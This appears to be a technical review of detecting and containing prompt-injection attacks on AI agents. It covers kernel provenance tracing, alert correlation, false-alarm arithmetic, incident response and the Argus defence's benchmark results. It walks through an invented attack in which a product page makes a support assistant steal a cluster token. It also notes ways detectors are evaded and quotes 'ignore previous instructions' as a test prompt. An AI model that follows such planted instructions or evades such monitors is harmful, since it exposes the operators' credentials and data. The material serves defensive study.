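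The researchers tested Agent-Warden with a planted task in which an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and then had it renamed. A separate monitoring program, which the agent hadn't started, later read the renamed file. Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 30 runs of each combination of two storage methods and two processor types. Langfuse, a tool that records an agent's activity from inside the application, stopped tracing the chain when the file reached the separate program.

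All 120 successful runs repeat one scenario, so they show that the rules work consistently, but not that they cover most attacks. The slowdown was 0.2% to 3.5% on an artificial workload of process and file operations. Agent-Warden doesn't follow data through network connections, pipes between programs or files mapped into memory. It can also lose a file's mark when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

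Under the fourth rule, a parent receives its child's mark even if it never uses the child's output. Cui and colleagues accept the resulting false links so that an attacker can't hide behind a process that lasts only a few milliseconds.

The bigger limitation for a service with many users is that a mark has only two states. It can show that a file came from the support assistant, but not which customer's conversation produced it, because every conversation leaves the same mark. To find the prompt responsible, the shop would have to combine Agent-Warden's records with a log of prompts. Cui and colleagues leave that step for future work.

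### How accurately can software rebuild a chain?

The best available measurement comes from a test of AScope, a system that matches an agent's log entries with kernel events by their times and shared identifiers. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests it on ten staged attacks involving several agents, with the correct answers marked by hand.

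AScope found 55 of the 72 malicious items, such as processes, files and agents, and wrongly flagged only two others. But it correctly rebuilt only 13 of the 23 complete attack paths and reported three false paths. Connecting the pieces of an attack is evidently harder than finding them, partly because AScope may merge two paths that pass through the same item. The support assistant's main process is such an item, because every customer's request passes through it.

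### The attack on the support assistant, step by step

The shop can build its own chain from fields its tools already record. In this invented timeline, a customer asks the support assistant about a product page that contains hidden instructions. The instructions target the credential file that holds the pod's ServiceAccount token.

| Seconds | Event | Recorded by | Link to an earlier event |
|---|---|---|---|
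| 0.0 | A customer's question reaches the application | Application log | Start of the chain: request identifier r-81, process 412 |
| 0.9 | Process 412 sends the model a prompt containing the page, which triggers a prompt alert | Host sensor | Process 412, and r-81 if the developers attach it |
| 3.2 | The model replies with a script to run | Host sensor | Same network connection as the prompt |
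| 3.3 | Process 412 starts the script as process 655 | System-call record | Parent process 412, and the script's text in the reply |
| 3.4 | Process 655 opens the ServiceAccount token | System-call record | Process 655, and the file path in the reply |
| 3.6 | Process 655 connects to the Kubernetes API server | System-call record | Process 655 in container c-19 |
| 3.6 | The assistant's ServiceAccount requests a list of secrets | Kubernetes audit log | The pod that contains c-19, through its network address and ServiceAccount |
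| 4.1 | Process 655 connects to an unfamiliar address | System-call record | Process 655, and the destination, which the hidden instructions named |

The last connection comes 0.9 seconds after the model's reply, outside AgentSight's time window. The process number still links it to the script, and the address in the hidden instructions links it directly to the prompt.

The link to the audit log is the weakest because the log doesn't record process IDs. If another program in the pod had contacted the API server at the same moment, an analyst couldn't be sure which program had requested the secrets. The assistant normally has no reason to contact the API server, so the match is fairly reliable in this case.

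A process number alone is not enough to identify a process. Each container numbers its processes separately, so the application may record itself as process 7 while a sensor on the host records it as process 412. The kernel also reuses numbers after processes exit. A reliable record therefore also includes the container and the process's start time, and the sensor must translate between the two sets of numbers.

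Kubernetes can remove a pod when traffic falls, and the evidence inside the container disappears with it. The sensor should add the pod's name, address and ServiceAccount to each event as it happens, because an investigator may not be able to look them up later.

### Where the chain breaks

The timeline works because process 412 is handling one customer. A busy assistant may handle dozens of conversations in one process, and all their prompts would then have the same process number.

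Timing does little to separate the replies. If other customers' replies arrive at random, at an average of one a second, the chance that at least one arrives in the half second before the script starts is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. With a window of 100 milliseconds, the chance is about 10%. At ten replies a second, it is over 99% for the half-second window and 63% for the 100-millisecond window. The script's text would still identify the right reply if the text were unusual, but not if the assistant ran the same order-lookup script for every customer.

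AgentLoupe labels threads instead of whole processes, which helps if each customer's request has its own thread. But many web servers handle many requests on one thread, switching between requests while waiting for replies. On such a server, a second customer's prompt might replace the thread's label before the first customer's script starts, and the script would inherit the wrong label. Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe with Claude Code, which doesn't serve many customers from one process.

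Queued work causes a different problem. If the assistant puts a refund request in a queue and a worker in another pod processes it ten minutes later, the worker has a different process number, container and probably ServiceAccount. AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden could follow a queue stored as an ordinary file on one machine, but they keep their labels in that machine's kernel, so the labels wouldn't reach a worker on another machine.

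The chain also breaks if a tool runs in its own pod, as Podala Narasimha recommends for scripts. The assistant's sensor records a connection to the tool's pod, and the tool's sensor records a new process. The connection's destination and time suggest that the two records are linked, but many customers' tool calls go to the same address.

The most dependable solution in all three cases is for the application to pass the request identifier to every step. If the queued job and the tool call both contain r-81, an analyst can follow them even when they run in different pods or after any delay. Developers have to add this themselves, and every component has to pass the identifier on.

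Calls to the model often lack an identifier. *SMetric* (2026) analysed two hours of traffic from two large clusters serving a commercial coding agent. Nothing in the requests identified their session, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards. *KAIROS* (2026), a system for running models efficiently (unrelated to the detector of that name in the previous section), starts each agent with a small program that puts an identifier in the agent's API key, the credential sent with every request. That would distinguish the shop's assistant from the shop's other agents, but not one customer from another.

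Developers can attach user and application details to calls to Microsoft's service, but Microsoft warns that a call still succeeds if they misspell a field name. The shop might discover the mistake only when an analyst opens an alert that doesn't identify the customer.

### One container for each session

A service can avoid much of this matching by giving every session its own container. King and colleagues did this to collect the agent sessions described in the previous section. A process inside one container can't be the child of a process in another, so each recorder followed only its own session's processes. To check, they ran 30 sessions in groups of three and gave each session's activity a distinctive tag. None of the 8,240 recorded events had a tag from another session.

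King and colleagues' method excludes agents that were already running when the recording began, which would rule out the support assistant's long-running main process. It also excludes agents that share a machine without a container or similar boundary, and agents built into desktop applications. A container identifies only the session, so in a session with fifty prompts, matching an event to the prompt that caused it would still require timing or shared text.

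The shop could run each script in its own temporary container and record r-81 when the container starts, without restarting the whole assistant for every customer. Everything in that container would then belong to r-81, no matter how long the script ran or how many customers were using the main process.

### How commercial consoles group alerts

Microsoft sends its AI alerts to Defender XDR, a console that combines alerts from its security products. Microsoft says teams can correlate them there with other incidents to see the full scope of an attack. It says Defender also automatically adds a new alert to an existing incident if the two are sufficiently related and close enough in time. Defender merges incidents that share users, devices, files, processes or an attacker's IP address, or that form a recognised sequence, such as a phishing email followed by a click on a malicious link.

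The exact criteria are proprietary, so the shop can't tell in advance whether Defender would put the alerts about the product page and the stolen token in the same incident. Some of the published exceptions could also separate them, since Defender doesn't merge an incident that an analyst has closed, or two incidents assigned to different people. If an analyst dismissed the prompt alert as a false alarm and a container alert arrived an hour later, someone would have to notice the connection and join them by hand.

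Correlation also depends on where the alerts are stored. A company can have several workspaces in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, but Defender correlates its own alerts only with those from the primary workspace. If the shop sent container alerts from another vendor's tool to a secondary workspace, Defender wouldn't connect them to its prompt alerts.

Google Cloud's Security Command Center console collects several kinds of findings, including results from Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses, and reports of unusual activity by agents' accounts. A service in preview also monitors agents hosted on Google's Agent Runtime for events such as an unexpected shell. Google Cloud's *Correlated Threats overview* describes a feature that combines related threat findings into one issue, with an explanation, so that analysts have fewer separate findings to read.

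Wiz describes a more specific link, between a process in a container and the cloud identity it uses. In its example, a downloaded script tries to open a remote shell and read credentials, and somebody then exports a database to outside storage. Wiz displays the suspicious input, the process activity and the cloud activity as one threat. If the identity link is accurate, it is better evidence of a connection than two alerts at about the same time. But Wiz doesn't explain how it connects the prompt to the process, and it gives no error rates.

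CrowdStrike is well placed to connect a prompt to what the container then does, because its container sensor captures calls to the model and also protects the container. The sensor could record the same process ID for the model call and the container activity. But CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't name the fields that customers would match in its SIEM or explain how much of the matching is automatic.

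A console that groups alerts also needs an alert from both the prompt detector and the container tool. If the detector flags the product page but the container tool has no rule against reading the token, the console has nothing to group the prompt alert with. AgentSight and AgentLoupe also link events that raise no alert, so they could still show that the agent opened the token.

### ARMO's objection

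In *AI Workload Security on Azure*, Hirschberg (2026) argues that Microsoft's tools produce useful alerts but don't assemble them into one account. In Hirschberg's example, a poisoned document makes an invoice-processing agent search the cluster, use its cloud identity to read stored secrets and customer records, and send a summary outside. Defender could show several alerts from the same cluster and period, but an analyst would have to work out whether one process had caused them all. Hirschberg distinguishes this correlation of alerts from process lineage.

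*AI Workload Security on GKE* (Ben Naim, 2026) similarly criticizes the tools for Google's Kubernetes service. In a hypothetical incident, Model Armor passes a carefully worded injection, and the agent then misuses a tool and an identity it is allowed to use. The screening log and the audit log look routine, and the container monitor reports nothing. Ben Naim says Google provides no ready-made rules to connect such records, so customers have to write and maintain their own.

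Microsoft lists processes and sequences of events among the things that incidents can have in common, so Defender considers more than the time and the cluster. Google's Correlated Threats is a ready-made way to combine findings. But neither company documents a chain from a particular prompt, through the process it started, to a file or connection. Grouping wouldn't help in Ben Naim's incident, because there are no alerts to combine.

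Hirschberg's article notes that Defender's container sensor collects process records. These could supply part of the causal chain, so Hirschberg overstates the case in saying that Sentinel's data contains no causal information about processes. Linking the prompt to the first process is harder, because Microsoft's prompt alerts come from its model service, which has no access to process IDs inside the shop's pod. Without a request identifier, an analyst has to match the two using the application's name, the user, the address and the time.

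ARMO has an interest in the comparison, since Ben Naim and Hirschberg are both ARMO executives and their articles recommend its product. Hirschberg estimates that an analyst would need two to four hours to understand the invoice attack with Microsoft's tools, but only minutes with ARMO's. No measurements support either estimate. ARMO says its sensors track processes, identity tokens and connections, and that a language model helps turn them into a narrative, but it doesn't publish how often the narrative links the wrong events.

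Ben Naim suggests asking vendors to show one incident that combines a prompt-screening record, a container finding and an identity event, without customer-written rules. This is a fair test for ARMO too, but a prepared demonstration could pass by grouping everything from one pod. The shop could make the test harder by staging the attack in the timeline while a second tester asks the same pod what "ignore previous instructions" means. Both prompts should raise alerts. A tool that traces causes would link the stolen token only to the product page, while one that groups by workload and time would probably include the second tester's question in the same incident.

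## How many false alarms does a second signal remove?

Requiring a suspicious container event as well as a prompt alert can remove almost all of a prompt detector's false alarms. How many it removes depends on how often harmless work sets off both tools. The share of remaining alerts that are real also depends on how rare attacks are.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined an office network whose computers produced 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day affected about ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belonged to an attack. Even if a detector caught every attack and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

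Catching fewer attacks made much less difference to the share of alarms that were correct. With the lower false-positive rate, a detector that caught every attack would be right in 66% of its alarms, and one that caught 70% of attacks would be right in 58%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited mainly by its ability to suppress false alarms. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are.

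Axelsson estimated the number of intrusions. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

Prompt detectors have the same problem. Shire and Kim report that, with the same error rates, a detector's precision is 89% when one prompt in ten is an attack, 43% when one in 100 is, and 7% when one in 1,000 is.

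Published tests tend to hide how many false alerts a detector would raise for each true one, because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that examine an agent's recorded actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The paper's own detector had an AUC of 0.879, which looks respectable, but it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

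Precision also depended on the kind of harmless activity. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but 3.9% if all were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A tool that monitors actions can therefore raise as many false alarms as one that checks prompts, and adding it doesn't help much unless the two make mistakes on different cases.

### A worked example with two signals

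The numbers in this example are invented. The support assistant handles 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. The prompt detector catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, so it raises 80 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, a precision of about 0.8%. An 80% catch rate is generous, since many of the detectors Liu tested caught far fewer attacks at that false-positive rate.

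Now suppose a suspicious container event, such as a new process opening a credential file, follows half of the flagged attacks and 0.1% of the flagged harmless prompts. If the shop raises an alert only when it sees both signals, it gets 40 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so precision rises to about 80%. Requiring the second signal removes 99.9% of the false alarms, but the shop now misses 60 attacks instead of 20.

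Bayes' rule gives the same answer and shows where the improvement comes from. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the number of attacks with the number of harmless prompts:

odds after an alert = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of attacks that trigger it divided by the share of harmless prompts that do. For the prompt detector, it is 0.80 / 0.01, or 80. For the container event, among prompts already flagged, it is 0.50 / 0.001, or 500.

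| Evidence | Calculation | Odds of an attack | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 to 999,900 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Prompt alert | 80 × 1/9,999 | about 1 to 125 | 0.8% |
| Prompt alert and container event | 500 × 80 × 1/9,999 | about 4 to 1 | 80% |

Szolovits (1999), in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*, argues that developers should report a detector's likelihood ratio because they can't know how common attacks will be where it will run. In one example, an alarm with a ratio of 100 goes off on two computers. The chance of a real intrusion is about 1% for a student with a slow dial-up connection, whom few people would bother to attack, and about 98% for a member of the IT staff just after hackers have announced an attack on the department.

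The base rate still matters with two signals. If the support assistant received ten attacks a day instead of 100, there would be four true joined alerts and the same ten false ones, so precision would be 29%. With one attack a day, it would be about 4%.

Some of the 60 missed attacks are more serious than others. The prompt detector never flagged 20 of them. It flagged the other 40, but no suspicious container event followed. In some of those 40 cases the model may have ignored the injected instruction, and in others the attack may have left no unusual trace in the container.

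### When the same work sets off both tools

Szolovits multiplies two detectors' likelihood ratios only when their results depend on whether there is an attack and not on each other. The worked example doesn't need this assumption because it uses the rate of container events among prompts already flagged. A team that measured a rate of 0.1% across all its traffic and assumed the same rate for flagged prompts could be badly wrong.

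Administrators' harmless requests can trigger both signals because they mention passwords, system settings and overriding defaults, then ask for work that starts shells and opens configuration files. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), harmless technical instructions made up 30% of a detector's false positives on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with attack-like words. Discussion of security or platforms made up another 26%. Many of those technical instructions could also produce unusual container events if an agent carried them out.

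Suppose the shop's engineers use the same assistant for maintenance. They write 400 of the 9,999 harmless prompts that the detector flags, and half of those 400 lead to a suspicious container event. That adds 200 false joined alerts to the ten or so from everyone else. The shop now has 40 true alerts and about 210 false ones, so precision falls from 80% to 16%.

| Flagged harmless prompts followed by a suspicious event | False joined alerts a day | Precision |
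|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 44% |
| 2.1% (the engineers' case) | 210 | 16% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4% |

The last row could describe a coding agent that starts shells and installs packages all day. Even in that case, the second signal removes 90% of the false alarms.

The correlation needed to cause this damage is surprisingly small. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a standard formula for how often two safeguards fail together, which works for any pair of yes-or-no results:

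P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each tool flags harmless prompts, and ρ is the correlation between them, which is 0 if their false alarms are independent and 1 if they always flag the same prompts. In the engineers' case, p₁ is 1%, p₂ is about 0.12% and ρ is only about 0.06. When false alarms are rare, a few shared causes can make both tools flag the same harmless prompt more often than coincidence does.

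Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured overlap between real safeguards. They tested seven, including a guard model and two probes, on harmless prompts. If the safeguards' mistakes had been independent, 81% of the prompts would have been refused by at least one of them. The actual figure was 60%, because the same prompts tended to trigger several safeguards. But when all seven ran as one system, it refused 83%, so separate tests don't reliably predict how a combined system will behave. A container tool examines different evidence from a prompt detector, so their mistakes may overlap less, but the shop would have to check.

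Careless linking causes another kind of false joined alert. In the original example, harmless prompts lead to about 1,000 suspicious container events a day. Suppose the assistant runs in twenty pods, and the shop's console joins any prompt alert to any container event in the same pod during the next minute. Each pod would have about 50 such events a day, so a false prompt alert would have about a 3.4% chance of being joined to an unrelated event. That would add roughly 340 false joined alerts, and precision would fall to about 10% even if no engineer used the assistant. Tracing process numbers and request identifiers avoids most of these accidental matches.

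The shop can measure the real rate by having someone review a few days of joined alerts and count the harmless ones. Grouping the harmless alerts by type of user would show whether they come from the engineers. If they do, the shop could send the engineers' maintenance work to a separate agent, or require further evidence before alerting on them, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address. Exempting engineers altogether would be dangerous, because an attacker who stole an engineer's account would be exempt too.

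### Requiring both signals, accepting either, or ranking

Suppose, in the original example, that the container tool also detects half of the attacks that the prompt detector misses and flags 0.1% of the other harmless prompts. The shop could combine the two signals in several ways:

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alert alone | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Container event alone | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
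| Either signal | 90 | 10,989 | 0.8% |
| Both signals | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Alerting on either signal catches the most attacks but produces more alerts than anyone could review. Requiring both signals keeps the queue manageable but misses more than half the attacks. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for web agents, describes a similar trade-off. Flagging text only when a majority of detectors flag it, instead of when any one does, reduces false positives but misses attacks that too few detectors catch.

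If the same harmless prompts set off both tools, alerting only when both fire produces more false alerts than it would if the tools' errors were independent. Alerting when either fires produces fewer, because a prompt that sets off both tools counts as one false alert.

A ranking avoids discarding alerts in advance. Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008), in *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, show that the best order is by likelihood ratio. Two detectors have four possible combinations of results, and there are sixteen rules for deciding which combinations should raise an alert. Sorting the combinations by likelihood ratio and choosing a cut-off leaves only five rules to consider, and together they give the best available trade-offs between missed attacks and false alarms. This is how the day's prompts would sort:

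| Prompt alert? | Container event? | Attacks | Harmless prompts | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| No | Yes | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Yes | No | 40 | 9,989 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 10 | 988,911 | 0.001% |

An analyst would read the 50 joined alerts first, then as many of the container events as time allowed. The prompt alerts without a container event would come last, although they include as many attacks as the joined alerts do. They are worth storing because an analyst who later learns the wording of one attack can search them for other attacks.

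Counting how many detectors agree is a poor substitute for the likelihood ratio. Gu and colleagues tested three intrusion detectors, Snort, PAYL and NetAD, on half an hour of a university department's web traffic with added attacks. An alert from PAYL alone deserved a higher rank than an alert from both Snort and NetAD.

The ranking can also use the detector's score, since a prompt that scores 0.99 is usually stronger evidence than one that barely passes the threshold. It should account for the possible damage too, because a moderately likely theft of a cluster credential may deserve attention before a very likely attempt to get the model to tell a rude joke.

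Attackers can change the likelihood ratios. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injection, the share of attacks their detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't test whether the longer injections would still fool an agent. But a ranking based on past attacks could put new ones near the bottom.

The shop also has to decide how long to wait for the second signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. The shop might hold a prompt alert for a minute to see what the container does, which would allow for audit records that arrive up to 30 seconds late. It should still keep the alert if nothing happens, because a script scheduled for the next hour would leave no sign within that minute. It also should not delay a serious container alert, such as an attempted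 escape, while waiting for a matching prompt.

### What to do with a joined alert

In the invented attack from the previous section, a customer asked about a product page that contained hidden instructions. The assistant's script then read the pod's ServiceAccount token, requested the cluster's secrets and contacted an unfamiliar address.

The analyst first checks that the prompt detection and the container telemetry are related, using the request identifier, the process tree and the file path in the model's reply. The analyst also needs to know which part of the prompt triggered the alert. In this case it was the web page, so suspending the customer's account would punish a victim. If an engineer sent the prompt, a quick call may be enough to resolve the alert.

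Next, the team should copy the full prompt, the page as the assistant received it, the model's reply, the script, the process record and the audit log to storage that the agent can't change. The attacker may edit the page later, and Kubernetes may remove the pod.

Cloud providers' advice differs on whether to collect evidence or isolate the pod first. The plan in AWS's *Incident response and forensics* is to isolate the pod, revoke its credentials and then capture memory and running processes. An article on AWS's security blog describes collecting memory, disks and logs before isolating the pod. Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* says the choice depends on the incident's severity and how certain the team is about the cause. It also advises considering whether an attacker who notices the response might delete data. If the sensors have already sent the prompt and process records to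 the SIEM, the team loses less evidence by isolating first.

Stopping the script's process is the narrowest way to interrupt the attack, and the agent may be able to continue with other work. The team may need to isolate the whole pod if it can't tell which processes the attacker controls. AWS recommends a network policy that denies all traffic to and from the pod, but this can fail in several ways:

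- Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that the connections allowed by different policies add up. If an existing policy lets the assistant contact the model gateway, a new deny-all policy won't cancel that permission. The team also has to remove the old policy or change the pod's labels so that it no longer applies.
- Kubernetes (2021) warns that some network plug-ins, such as Flannel, don't support network policies at all. The shop should test isolation before it needs it.
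- AWS notes that a network policy may not contain an attacker who has reached the host. The team would then have to isolate the host, which affects every container on it.

Isolating the pod also doesn't stop someone from using a token that has already left it. The script contacted an unfamiliar address after reading the token, so the team should assume that someone else has a copy. Deleting the pod can invalidate the token, but not immediately. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* says that the cluster rejects a token tied to a particular pod from 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time. That is a long time when the attack in the timeline took about four seconds, and deleting the pod also destroys evidence. Removing the ServiceAccount's permissions is usually faster and leaves the pod available for inspection. The shop should also remove the permissions of any cloud account the pod uses,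 after checking which other workloads would lose access.

Revoking the token doesn't recover anything the attacker has already read. If the request for the cluster's secrets succeeded, the shop has to replace every password and key it returned.

The team can then search stored prompts, including those that never raised an alert, for the page's address and for unusual phrases from the hidden instructions. Attackers can easily reword a page, so the team should also search the container records for connections to the unfamiliar address, which could reveal other victims whose prompts the detector missed. AWS says that if one pod in a Deployment (a group of identical pods) is compromised, the others probably are too. That applies to a flaw in the shared software, but an injection reaches a pod only through its prompts, so these searches are a better guide to which pods followed the page's instructions.

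Google Cloud points out that if a Deployment manages the agent's pod, Kubernetes will start a replacement when the team deletes the pod, and the replacement might read the same page. To shut down the agent, the team has to delete the Deployment or reduce it to zero pods, stop the agent's sandboxes, remove any queued or scheduled jobs and revoke the agent's credentials for remote tools. Podala Narasimha warns that an injection can persist in an agent's long-term memory, so the team should inspect the memory before restarting the agent.

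Before the restart, the team needs to fix whatever let the attack succeed. In *Defender for AI services*, a Microsoft blog post, Swift (2025) recommends applying the smallest control that works, then repeating the same attack to confirm that the risk has fallen. In this case, the shop could stop giving the assistant's scripts a token, then serve a test page with the same hidden instructions.

### Which responses can be automatic?

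A response is safer to automate when a mistake affects few people and somebody can easily reverse it:

| Response | Safe to automate? | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Save the prompt and process record | Yes, with restricted access | An extra copy of personal data |
| Search for the same text or address | Yes | Some computing time |
| Pause tool calls in one conversation | Usually | One customer waits |
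| Stop a process in a temporary sandbox | Usually | One task fails |
| Isolate a pod | Only if it serves one session or others can take over | Other customers may lose their sessions |
| Remove the agent's cluster permissions | Only if no other workload shares its account | The agent can't use the cluster |
| Delete the workload | No | The service stops and evidence may be lost |

A team can estimate how reliable an alert must be before an automatic response is worthwhile. If *C* is the cost of a mistaken response and *B* is the loss that a correct one prevents, the response pays for itself when:

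precision > C / (B + C)

Suppose stopping a process by mistake costs the shop $1, while stopping a real theft saves $9,500. Stopping the process is then worthwhile even if the alert's precision is only 1%. If isolating the whole pod as well would prevent another $500 of losses in a real attack but cost $500 in lost orders after a false alarm, the team should automate isolation only if more than half of its alerts are real. The joined alerts in the original example meet that threshold, with a precision of 80%, but precision in the engineers' case is only 16%.

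Attackers can also exploit an automatic response. If every joined alert isolated a pod that many customers shared, someone could plant a crude prompt injection in a product review and disconnect customers whenever the assistant followed it. The shop could limit how many pods the system may isolate in an hour and have it call a person once it reaches the limit.

The agent needs its own limits for incidents that spread faster than people can respond. Podala Narasimha recommends circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when its behaviour crosses a set limit, along with caps on its spending and rate of actions. The shop could set a circuit breaker to suspend the assistant's tools if several conversations produced joined alerts within a few minutes. Customers could still ask questions while an analyst investigated, but the assistant couldn't run scripts or look up orders.

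## Does linking prompts to system actions stop more attacks?

A rule that requires both a prompt alert and a container event can't catch more attacks than the prompt detector alone. A defence can catch more if it compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for, because it can then stop an action even when every prompt looked harmless. In November 2026, Kashyap and colleagues published tests of Argus, a system that does this. It stopped far more attacks than a text classifier, but its results varied widely with the model and the kind of attack.

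### How Argus turns a request into permissions

In an example from Kashyap and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project folder. A file that the agent reads contains a planted instruction to upload the developer's cloud credentials to an outside host. Argus handles the session in these steps:

1. It uses a uprobe to copy the agent's request to the model just before encryption. It accepts text as the user's request only if the same text also arrived through a channel that the user controls, such as the command line or the terminal. Text from a file or web page fails that test.
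2. A language model reads the accepted request, and nothing else, and lists the files and hosts it names and what the user wants done with each. Argus discards any name that doesn't appear word for word in the request. To grant permission to change or delete a file, the model also has to quote the words that ask for it.
3. Argus adds some standing permissions. The agent can read and change files in its working folder, and an administrator can allow resources that many tasks need, such as a public registry of software packages.
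4. The kernel checks these permissions when a process tries to send data over the network, change a file outside the permitted folders or delete a file that existed before the session. If no permission applies, it pauses the process before the operation takes effect.
5. Argus checks again after working out which file or host a shortened or indirect name refers to. If it still finds no permission, a second language model judges whether the task needs the operation. Argus allows the operation only if the model approves with a confidence of at least 0.7.
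6. Otherwise, Argus kills the paused process and any processes it started. The agent itself keeps running.

Most other operations, including ordinary file reads, go ahead immediately. In the example, the injected command makes one program read the credential file and pass the contents to a second program for uploading. Argus lets the first program read the file but marks the data as sensitive. The mark follows the data to the second program, and the kernel pauses that program's connection. Argus then kills the second program because the developer never mentioned the destination host. The command fails, and the agent resumes fixing the test.

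Marks spread through child processes, files and pipes, much like the labels in AgentLoupe. A marked process can send data without further checks only to hosts that the user named. The second model must approve any connection it makes to the package registry, while an unmarked process can connect freely. This helps when an attacker splits a theft into steps that each look permitted, such as archiving a credential with one command and uploading the archive to an allowed host with another.

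Ending the whole session would be simpler than killing one process, but the user would lose their work so far, and anyone who could plant a crude instruction could interrupt the task. Argus allows ten interventions in a session before it ends the agent, which limits how often a hijacked agent can retry. Kashyap and colleagues tried four limits, and ten was the smallest that no harmless session came close to reaching.

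### Testing Argus with real commands

Liu tested prompt detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated assistant. AgentDojo's tools are simulated functions, so an attack there leaves no system calls for a kernel monitor to check. ORBIT, the benchmark built to test Argus, extends AgentDojo but uses mini-swe-agent, a small agent that runs real shell commands.

ORBIT has 126 attack scenarios in nine groups. Most plant instructions in something the agent reads during its task, such as a web page, local file, search results or software build logs. The 43 harmless scenarios use the same tasks with nothing planted. Each attack leaves a distinctive trace if it works, such as a particular file or network request. ORBIT scores attacks by this trace, not by Argus's alerts, so an attack that Argus detects too late still counts as successful.

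Kashyap and colleagues ran every scenario five times with each of four models. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of the five runs, so a defence had to stop it in all five.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Harmless scenarios with a false alarm | Tasks completed without Argus | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
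| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |

Argus reduced successful attacks with every model. The reported drop for GPT-5.1, from 97.3% to 38.9%, is slightly overstated. The detailed results show that only the 38.9% includes the fifteen scenarios that attack the monitor itself, none of which disabled it. Over the 111 scenarios that both figures cover, the success rate fell from 97.3% to 44.1%.

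The perfect result for Claude Opus 4.7 is due in large part to the model itself. ORBIT counts an attack as stopped if Argus blocked it or if the model did not follow the planted instruction. Only 9 of those 111 attacks worked on Opus without Argus, so 92% failed even without it. GPT-5.1 followed the planted instructions in 108 of the 111, so it is a much better test of what Argus adds.

The completion rates are encouraging because they show that an agent can usually finish its job after Argus kills a process. But they come from runs that contained an attack, so they don't measure how many harmless tasks failed because of a false alarm, which is what a team would most want to know about GLM-5.2.

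### Where attacks still got through

Argus did best against attacks that made the agent do something conspicuous. It did much worse when an attack used the same kinds of operation as the task. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded with Argus running:

| Attack group | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in documentation | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Instructions in build logs | 0% | 7% | 20% |
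| Theft of credentials | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| Instructions in a local file | 53% | 53% | 80% |
| Instructions in a web page | 53% | 60% | 80% |
| Instructions in search results | 80% | 67% | 60% |

These tasks normally involve reading files, searching and fetching pages, so the permissions often can't distinguish an attack from ordinary work, and the second language model has to decide. Some figures in the table are also low partly because models refused the attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, never followed the planted commands or the credential instructions, even without Argus.

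The web-page results matter most for the shop's support assistant, which opens any page a customer links to. The link also makes the page's host a permitted destination, so if the attacker owns that host, Argus's network check might not stop the assistant from sending stolen data there.

Argus also offers little protection when the harmful instruction is in the user's own request. In one group of 15 scenarios that tested this, 14 attacks succeeded on GPT-5.1. Kashyap and colleagues exclude direct injection from the attacks Argus is meant to stop, because Argus treats the user's request as the source of permission. A prompt detector could still raise an alert in those cases. Six other scenarios tested Argus's rules on network connections. Half of them succeeded on three of the models, no fewer than without a defence.

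False alarms depended heavily on the model. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised false alarms in 12 of the 43 harmless scenarios, including all five that involved web pages. Kashyap and colleagues attribute the problem to hosts that the user never named but the agent finds while working. With GPT-5.1, Argus raised none on the same tasks, so a team would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models. Even zero false alarms in 43 scenarios is compatible with an actual rate of about 7%.

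### Argus against a text classifier and CaMeL

Kashyap and colleagues compared several defences on GPT-5.1, the model that followed planted instructions most often:

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Tasks completed | Harmless scenarios with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 61.1% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 54.8% | 77.0% | 4.7% |
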